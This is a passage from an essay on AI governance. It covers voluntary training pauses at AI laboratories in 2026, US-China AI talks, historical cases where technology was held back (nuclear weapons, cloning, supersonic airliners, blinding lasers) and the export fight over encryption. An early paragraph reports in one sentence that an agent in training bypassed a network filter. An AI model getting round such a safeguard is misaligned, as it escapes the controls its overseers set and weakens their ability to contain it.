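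OpenAI then announced in August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent in training bypassed a network filter, the Press Trust of India reported.

On 12 September Amodei published the first part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth. In theory each could have slowed down at once. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that the companies' proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on government rules. It lists the main obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and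 opposition from President Trump.

Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining by six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* on 30 November, the day Amodei published the second part of his essay. In a passage reposted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay. He calls it very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

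Anthropic also stopped using each newly trained frontier model to research more capable successors during the model's first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, recounts that OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits the same day on how far AI may surpass humans. They wanted laboratories to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

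At least one rival did not slow down in the meantime. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Anthropic also continued to sell new products, releasing its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause had happened. No outsider saw the original date, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to resume. The best evidence is a prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October that mentions a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something. But rivals can't tell how long the pause will last, and in an assurance game, a pause they can't check does little to change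 what they expect.

These delays count against the strongest version of the argument, in which any developer that eases off must lose its place. Anthropic eased off while Google was releasing models, and it judged the consequences bearable. Amodei said in October that the company had also held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. But all of these pauses were temporary and voluntary, each firm could end its own, and none bound a rival. A six-week delay at one company is consistent with any value of *L* in the example, because a firm can often withstand a short delay even if abstaining would do it too much harm.

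Binding restraint would mean a law covering all American laboratories or an agreement between states, like the treaties rivals have sometimes used to limit their weapons. Amodei wants such a law, but not a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices made by AI developers and the societies that govern AI. He therefore treats powerful AI as more or less certain to arrive, but thinks people can still influence how it does.

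A developer that reasons this way may add to the pressure it describes. The blogger thezvi makes this criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* of Anthropic's "race to the top", its policy of leading by example so that competitors copy its safety practices. Anthropic has to stay near the front to set the example, which also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence. Amodei replies that competitors do copy the practices. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible policy, those companies soon take an interest in it. The policy could both spread safety practices and intensify the race.

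### Whether China would continue alone

Many American politicians see China as the rival that matters and assume it would carry on at full speed if the United States slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this assumption. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. It compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader, because they distil American models and borrow methods that American laboratories have already shown to work.

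Suppose Chinese companies gain six months of progress by closely following American ones, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, limits on American companies' compute or on automated research would reduce the American lead more, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

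If that is right, the example above understates the payoff from slowing alone. With *L* at 200, a side that slows alone gets none of the prize and ends up with −20. If it kept half the prize because the racer depended on its work, it would end up with 30, which is better than the 24 it gets when both race. This applies to a leader with a follower behind it, and applies less to two American companies that are level with each other.

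Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks an American slowdown would not be enough, because making superintelligence safe would take many more years than the United States' lead over China allows. He thinks a very low risk therefore probably requires an agreement with China. He proposes pausing AI research first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resuming as slowly as possible only if negotiations fail. Much of his disagreement with ChinaTalk is about how long a delay is needed, since the American lead might allow a delay of some months but not one of ten years.

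### What the two governments agreed

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical apart from that term. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

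Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and share good ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety management but mentions no limit on development. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

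Neither government promised to slow its AI development. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, his government had again restricted China's access to advanced chips. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump acknowledged that AI had some bad elements but rejected any global regulation that might restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Analysts in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* saw few concrete American gains from the year's three summits. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

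Still, an incident channel has some value in an assurance game. If one side can explain an accident quickly, the other is less likely to mistake it for a secret attempt to race ahead. The channel doesn't let either side check whether the other has slowed down, and neither side had slowed down by the end of November.

### Who gains from a slowdown

American law had not changed either. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan's reprint found no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House on 29 September. One reason people resist regulation is that they suspect the leading companies want it for their own protection. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He argued that audits and assessments are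 fixed costs, which a giant with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that frontier laboratories would be able to write the rules aimed at them and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker reports that he also faulted Amodei for ignoring how regulators might misuse their power.

The example shows how the charge could be true. If both sides slow, they share the prize, and a newcomer gets nothing because the game includes only those two sides. Investors also did not treat Anthropic's delay as a large cost. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

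A company can also sincerely ask for a law and keep racing until it gets one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 45 for racing would cut the lone racer's payoff from 80 to 35, and the payoff when both race from 24 to −21. Each company would then do better by slowing, whatever its rival did, and both would get 50 instead of 24. Without the penalty, neither would slow down alone. A company may therefore ask for the same law because it fears the race or because it wants protection from competitors.

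Whether a law would favor incumbents depends more on its wording than on its sponsors' motives. A waiting period for companies that use frontier models to build their successors would mainly burden the incumbents, while requiring audits of everyone who adapts a small model would have the effect Sacks fears. Exempting small models would answer his objection about cost, but safety advocates have long warned that models people can download and alter carry risks of their own.

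## Technologies that were held back, and attempts that failed

Some valuable technologies have stayed unbuilt for a long time, so rivals don't always build what one side declines to build. Barnett and colleagues themselves acknowledge that regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States and that nobody is known to have cloned a human being. They respond with a test meant to separate the technologies that people can hold back from those they can't.

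### The substitutes test

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can hold a technology back if a substitute works about as well and costs little more. For example, a country without nuclear power can still heat its homes with coal or gas. People can also hold a technology back if its advantage takes a long time to arrive, as with cloning. But if a technology does something that nothing else can do and quickly makes its adopters much richer or stronger, people can only delay it or regulate its use. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to be this kind of technology.

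Drago objects that nobody could prove such a test wrong, so the rough ratings below are based on what people could reasonably have said about each technology at the time.

| Technology | Substitute at the time | Advantage to adopters | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, 1500s | Copying by hand, far dearer | Quick and large | Restraint fails |
| Textile machinery, from 1774 | Hand spinning, far dearer | Quick and large | Restraint fails |
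| Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Nothing of similar power | Quick and overwhelming | Restraint fails |
| Supersonic airliner, 1963–71 | Ordinary jets | Doubtful | Restraint can work |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | Large, but years away | Restraint can work |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Ordinary weapons | Small | Restraint can work |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | Ordinary reproduction | Decades away | Restraint can work |

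Whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on policy. Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and that subsidies kept renewable energy going until it could compete. A technology that nobody can give up now may therefore be easy to give up decades later, if an alternative has been funded in the meantime.

### Supersonic airliners and blinding lasers

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would help pay for a supersonic airliner. Pan Am had taken options on the Anglo-French Concorde that week. Boeing won the contract, but campaigners objected to the sonic boom, some scientists feared for the ozone layer, and economists doubted that airlines could make money from the aircraft. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop the funding, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration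 banned civil supersonic flight over land.

Supporters had warned that foreign rivals would take the market, and those rivals did build supersonic airliners. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. America lost very little by stopping while others continued, since most travellers were content with ordinary jets. This fits the substitutes test and shows that a rival can gain almost nothing by building what another country has given up. However, the restraint was never permanent. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

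Blinding lasers are a purer case of restraint, because cost had little to do with the decision to ban them. By the early 1990s, several armies were working on lasers that could burn a soldier's retina, and in 1995 a Chinese state company was offering one for sale. That October, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. It took effect in 1998. More than a hundred states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is known to have used such weapons on any scale since.

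The ban is narrow. Armies may still use lasers that temporarily dazzle people, and the protocol doesn't cover accidental blinding when a laser is aimed at an enemy's sights. Armies also have a substitute for blinding soldiers, since they can still shoot them. By the substitutes test, the protocol is therefore weak evidence that states would ban a weapon that would win a war. But the states agreed to it before anyone had fought a war with blinding lasers, so governments don't always need a disaster before they act.

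### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, for fear of creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. No law required researchers to comply, but as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and kept a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976 and relaxed them later as the fears faded.

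The pause lasted about seven months and evidently did the field no great harm, since by 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Barnett and colleagues allow for delay, so the pause doesn't contradict them, but it counts against the view that ambitious scientists in competing laboratories can't be persuaded to wait. Berg and his colleagues had an easier task because few laboratories could do the work, most American ones depended on a single public funder, and companies had hardly any money at stake.

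Human reproductive cloning became a practical question in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within days, the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law against human reproductive cloning. A company called Clonaid claimed in December 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it never produced proof. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, which suggests that biology is no longer the main obstacle to cloning humans.

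Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a counterexample. They reply that cloning would take many decades, or even centuries, to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. That seems right about competition between states, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other. But a fertility clinic could have sold cloning to childless couples at once, and some doctors announced that they would. Laws and public disgust held back a market that already existed. So did the danger to the child, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. And if the advantage might take centuries, cloning could remain unused until 2100 without counting against their theory.

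Grace (2022) notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that countries have done little to clone or genetically modify people, even though doing so would make them more competitive and they never explicitly coordinated to hold back. One scientist in China did edit babies' genes, and a court sent him to prison. His case shows that individuals may break a widely shared rule without the rest of the world following.

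### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test of whether humanity can control technology, because they are orders of magnitude more powerful than any conventional alternative. Much of the history supports them. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so every great power of the time had the weapon within twenty years. South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, reports nine nuclear-armed states and an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

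Yet the weapons spread far less than well-informed people expected. On 21 March 1963, when four states had the bomb, a reporter asked President Kennedy about a test ban after years of failed talks (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). Kennedy predicted that without an agreement there might be ten nuclear-armed nations by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, according to Realtime1960s, a summary of the day's news. The actual numbers were about six and seven, counting Israel, which doesn't acknowledge its weapons, and India, which tested a device in 1974.

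Kennedy's forecast was conditional, which complicates the comparison. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did agree to stop all tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968. If Kennedy was right about what would have happened without such agreements, they explain part of the gap between his forecast and the outcome, but nobody can say how much.

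Governments also stopped for reasons other than the treaty. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, reports that states have undertaken or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If each programme belonged to a different state, at least 22 of those states have no nuclear weapons today. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s after a long domestic argument. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and Libya traded its programme in 2003 for an end to its isolation.

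A determinist can reply that some of these countries did have a substitute, an ally's bomb. This is a good reply for South Korea, which had less need of its own weapon while the United States promised to defend it. It is less convincing for Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and lay close to the Soviet Union, although Swedish officers privately hoped for American help. The reply also stretches the idea of a substitute a long way, because American protection is a promise that governments negotiated partly to stop the weapons from spreading. If promises count as substitutes, diplomats can create the conditions under which restraint works.

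Physics helped as well. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither is easy to get:

1. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For a weapon, engineers usually raise this to around 90%, typically by passing uranium gas through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges.
2. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A state has to make it in a reactor and then separate it chemically from intensely radioactive fuel.

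Producing enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes specialised equipment, large sites and years of work. Inspectors can weigh the material, take samples and check whether any is missing. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons was much harder to contain than the material for them. In the mid-1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists to design a bomb using only published sources. They produced a credible design, but they couldn't have produced the fissile material it required. Governments could therefore limit the spread of nuclear weapons without controlling everyone who understood nuclear physics. Whether controlling advanced chips could limit AI development in the same way depends on how scarce the chips are and how easy they are to detect.

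Scarce material slowed determined states but didn't always stop them. Pakistan built its bomb with centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The system of nuclear controls is now under strain. SIPRI reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. China has about 620 warheads and is adding more faster than any other country. Several states without nuclear weapons are giving them a larger role in their defence plans.

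The substitutes test therefore correctly predicts that the strongest powers would build the bomb and keep it, but it is a poor guide to how many other states would. Which of these matters more for AI depends on where the danger comes from. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe for everyone, limiting the number of builders to nine, as happened with the bomb, would not prevent it, because the first builder could cause it. If the danger grows with the number of people who hold a powerful system, then keeping the number of nuclear states low for sixty years counts as a considerable success.

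### Machinery and printing

Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery at home is a better example for the determinist. Barnett and colleagues date the ban to the early nineteenth century, but Parliament began it in 1774. Parliament also forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and kept some restrictions on exporting machines until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, left for America having memorized the designs. Within about a year he was spinning cotton yarn by water power in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, another emigrant, was building machines in what is now Belgium by 1799.

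The ban failed, as the test implies it would. But Parliament was trying to keep a monopoly on machinery that British mills used every day, and nobody in power wanted to do without it. The failure shows how hard it is to deny others a profitable technology while using it oneself, which is a different problem from the one facing rivals who have agreed to stop together. It is also unclear how long the ban delayed foreign competitors, because Britain led the world in textiles for decades partly for other reasons.

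Most rulers who censored printing didn't want to abolish it. Francis I of France did forbid all printing in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he suspended the order within weeks. Catholic governments more often required a licence for each book and punished printers who went without one. From 1559 the papacy also published an index of forbidden books. Barnett and colleagues count these efforts as a failure because Protestantism spread anyway.

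Protestantism spread in some places but barely took hold in Spain or Italy. The Inquisition did far more there than censor books, so censorship can't be the whole explanation. In Protestant England, governments limited the presses themselves, and for much of the period between 1586 and 1695 the law confined printing almost entirely to London and the two university towns. Secret presses and foreign printers still got forbidden pamphlets to readers. Governments could therefore partly restrict an extremely valuable technology for a century, even though they couldn't eliminate it. Likewise, the American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s, another of the essay's examples, is mainly evidence about controlling how a technology spreads.

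### Cases that people forget

These seven cases are well known, so they may not be representative. Maas argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and the arms-control efforts that failed to stop them, but tend to overlook weapons that were proposed and never built. Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era.

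In comments on his project, Maas says he has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need much more investigation. His example of Japan, whose rulers are said to have banned firearms for some 250 years, shows why that caution is justified. Historians have since found that the government restricted guns more than it banned them, and that many villagers kept them to scare animals off their crops. Japan was also at peace and largely closed to foreigners, so its rulers had little to fear from neighbours with better guns. The restraint ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853, much as Dafoe's account of military competition would suggest.

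Maas doesn't claim that any of this makes AI easy to restrain. He lists features that seem to have helped people abandon earlier technologies on their own: a long and uncertain path to a working product with nothing profitable to sell on the way, a single institution in firm control of the work, and public aversion. He finds these absent or weaker in AI. Developers sell each new model while they work on the next, and several companies in at least two countries are doing the same research. He adds that AI lacks many of the features that have allowed states to agree on weapons bans.

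### Whether the cases are really restraint

A sceptic can say that most of these technologies were simply bad investments. The American airliner would probably have lost money. Nuclear-powered aircraft were heavy and dangerous to their crews. Project Westford, which put millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, lost its purpose once communications satellites worked. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of 1910 stored so little energy that this explanation seems unnecessary. If people gave up these technologies because they were useless, the cases don't show whether a technology as valuable as AI can be held back.

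This objection holds in many cases. Maas agrees that some governments stopped because they thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He finds political instability or quarrels between institutions in other cases, and real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few. He warns against assuming that a cancelled project was always hopeless. A general who cancels a weapon for moral reasons may leave much the same record as one who cancels it because it doesn't work.

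Some researchers have looked specifically for cases that the objection can't reach. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects technologies that people had large, concrete incentives to pursue but resisted because of ethical concerns or risks to others. A related list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates what was at stake in three of them:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance to cool it, could be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments that would have to come first.
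- Nuclear power would have been worth between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year, to countries that rejected it. Italy voted against it in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to shut down its plants.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives from COVID-19, and between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Ethics boards, which American law has required since 1974, are slow to allow them.

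The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they don't measure profit. The benefits of a cooler planet would go to billions of people, so no company could collect the trillions by going ahead alone. An AI developer keeps a good part of what it earns, so its incentive to proceed is stronger than the totals suggest. The estimates do refute the idea that people give up only worthless technologies. Grace also gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

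She also questions how strong economic forces are when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. A determinist would call that eleven-year delay short, but it would be very long for a government that wants time to prepare for a technology.

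The sceptic's objection can even support the case for restraint. Grace points out that nobody feels pressure to build a machine that only harms its owner. If a kind of AI would probably destroy the people who built it, it is a worthless technology too, however impressive it is. This argument works only if developers believe the AI would probably destroy them and don't expect to profit before it does.

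### Why people rarely examined a slowdown

Grace complained more broadly that people worried about AI used to dismiss slowing it down without first examining the idea. She wrote in December 2022 that some of them had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, which they accepted was hugely ambitious, yet they thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade enough researchers and governments to wait. She argued that both plans should be judged by the same standard, but didn't claim that slowing down was certain to be right.

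She also suspects that people habitually dismiss limited effects, treating a delay as worthless if it can't last forever and a rule as worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. The pause on recombinant DNA and the treaties on nuclear weapons would fail both standards. Her charge of neglect is out of date now that the heads of the largest laboratories have publicly endorsed a slower pace, but that habit is still common in arguments that AI is inevitable.

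### How far the record reaches

One sound case is enough to disprove the claim that people never hold back a technology they could use, and there are several. But these cases don't show how likely restraint is for AI, because Maas and AI Impacts searched for examples of restraint, and nobody has made a matching list of tempting technologies that went ahead. If all 160 of Maas's candidates held up, the rate of restraint would be 80% if they came from 200 comparable technologies and 1% if they came from 16,000. Nobody knows the total, and both counts omit the forgotten cases that Maas describes.

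Even with a reliable rate, people would still disagree about which cases resemble AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) concludes that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. In the later essay *No True Scotland*, Maas criticises people who dismiss awkward cases because they come from the wrong kind of society. He recommends considering evidence from many societies and then debating how much weight each case deserves.

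Among the seven cases here, nuclear weapons deserve a good deal of weight because the military advantage was enormous and the rivals were deeply hostile. Cloning deserves less because hardly anyone stood to gain quickly. Someone who reasons mainly from the nuclear case should expect the leading powers to build advanced AI, but shouldn't assume that everyone else will soon have it. Slower spread depends on something like enriched uranium, which a state can't copy from a published design. AI software is even easier to move than the spinning machine design that Slater memorized and took to America.

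## Whether software can be governed

The claim that governments can't regulate AI without controlling all code rests largely on a difference between software and machinery. Samuel Slater still had to build his spinning machines once he reached America, while someone who receives a program from abroad has almost nothing to build. People made the same claim about other software long before they made it about AI.

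### The case that governments can't do it

Software is so easy to copy that destroying copies of a program achieves little while one survives. Border controls don't help much either. Customs officers can open a crate, but to find a forbidden file they would have to read everyone's internet traffic, and the sender can encrypt the file first.

John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, turned this into a political doctrine. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), he told the world's governments that they had "no sovereignty" where internet users gathered. He was responding to a telecommunications law that President Clinton had just signed. In his covering email, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration*, Barlow complained that swearing online could bring a $250,000 fine under the law. The US Supreme Court struck down the law's ban on indecency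 in 1997, so a branch of government stopped it rather than the nature of the internet.

Twenty years later, Barlow still defended the declaration. Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* suggests that the fight over copyright was his best example. American courts forced the music-sharing service Napster to close in 2001, and its users moved to other services.

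The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow made a more technical version of the argument in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011). A general-purpose computer can run any program. Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to make one that runs every program except the forbidden ones, so legislators who try to ban a program will end up demanding computers that spy on their owners. He thought the copyright wars were only "a skirmish" before larger fights of this kind, as Williamson (2012) recounts in *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*. In *Dead canary in the coalmine*, he called the general-purpose nature of computers "an iron law of nature".

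Mathematics partly supports his claim. Suppose a company sells a checker that correctly reports, for any program, whether running it would copy a film.

1. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P with its outputs switched off and then, if P ever finishes, copies a film.
2. The new program copies a film exactly when P finishes.
3. The checker could therefore tell, for every possible P, whether P ever finishes.
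4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker can't exist.

However, the proof rules out only a perfect checker. A manufacturer can still build a computer that runs only approved programs, which is roughly how an iPhone works. Such a computer rejects many harmless programs, and determined owners sometimes get around the restriction, but it keeps most forbidden software off most devices. Doctorow objects to it mainly on moral grounds, because the owner no longer controls the machine.

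He also doesn't think harmful software should go unchecked. Hertling quotes him admitting that some future programs will alarm even him. In the closing passage reproduced in Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, he asks for ways other than spyware to limit the harm that general-purpose computers do.

EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing*, a reply from his former colleagues, pointed out that storage and heavy processing were moving from people's own machines to the cloud. This matters for AI because most people use frontier models on a company's servers, so the company can block a user without access to the user's computer.

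From the New World's essay *Licensing AI Means Licensing the Whole Economy* makes a different argument, that AI is applied mathematics, which no official could sensibly license. In it, the policy analyst James Pethokoukis remarks that if AI is used everywhere, a department to manage AI would be like one to manage the economy. The essay also compares AI to the programming language C++. When someone writes a hacking tool in C++, courts punish that person, not the language's inventors or its other users.

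But governments already regulate applied mathematics where it affects people. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even if statistics supported the difference. American lenders may not use race in a credit score. Officials can enforce such rules by examining prices and decisions, without searching every actuary's computer for a forbidden formula. These rules could be compatible with the essay's argument, since they concern what people do with the mathematics. It is harder to say whether governments can also regulate how software is made and published, which the American government spent the 1990s trying to do.

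### The encryption dispute

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A computer that tries a million keys a second can test every 40-bit key in under two weeks, but would need about 10²⁵ years to test every 128-bit key. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition because it would stop intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. Exporting it required a licence, and in the early 1990s companies could get easy approval only for mass-market products with keys of about 40 bits or less.

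In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Others posted it online, and copies soon went abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before closing the case in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover print. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages and rebuilt the software from them.

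The White House tried a different approach in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls while leaving police a way in. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it.
2. With every call, the chip sent a data field that identified the chip and contained the key for that call in scrambled form.
3. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, unscramble the field and listen.

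In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip, which the US government had designed to encrypt phone calls while letting police decrypt them. Each chip sent a field that police could use to recover the call's key, and the receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum. Because the checksum has only 65,536 possible values, a user could generate fake fields until the chip accepted one, and so keep the strong encryption while preventing police from decrypting the call. The chip was also voluntary, and few people would pay for a phone that the government could tap when they could get PGP for free. By 1996 the plan had effectively failed.

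#### Bernstein and Junger

Meanwhile, programmers had begun to challenge the export rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. Officials told him that he needed one for the source code, his academic paper and even instructions in English, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). He sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in April 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and later that year she ruled the licensing scheme unconstitutional. At about the same time, the government moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in August 1997 she ruled against the new regulations too.

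On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. On 30 September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it is no longer a precedent. The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed the rules first. The court sent the case back to Judge Patel in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Accounts of the dispute often end with the May 1999 ruling, including the summary in EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, which says that the court found the rules unconstitutional.

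Bernstein also challenged the new rules, and sources disagree about when and why that case ended. The Clearinghouse dates the end to July 2003 and says he lacked standing, meaning he had no injury a court could remedy. McCullagh (2003) reported the dismissal on 15 October, and according to a summary on Bernstein's own site, cr.yp.to, the dispute was not ripe, or ready for a court to decide. Both reasons are compatible with a judge finding no immediate threat to him. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) quotes Judge Patel as saying he could return if the government threatened to enforce the rules against a specific activity. She relied on a government lawyer's assurances that it would not, and never decided whether the new rules were constitutional.

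Peter Junger, who taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University, brought a similar case. He also feared that the rules might keep him from admitting foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. Officials told him in 1997 that four of five programs he had submitted fell under the controls. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence for an electronic version with the same code.

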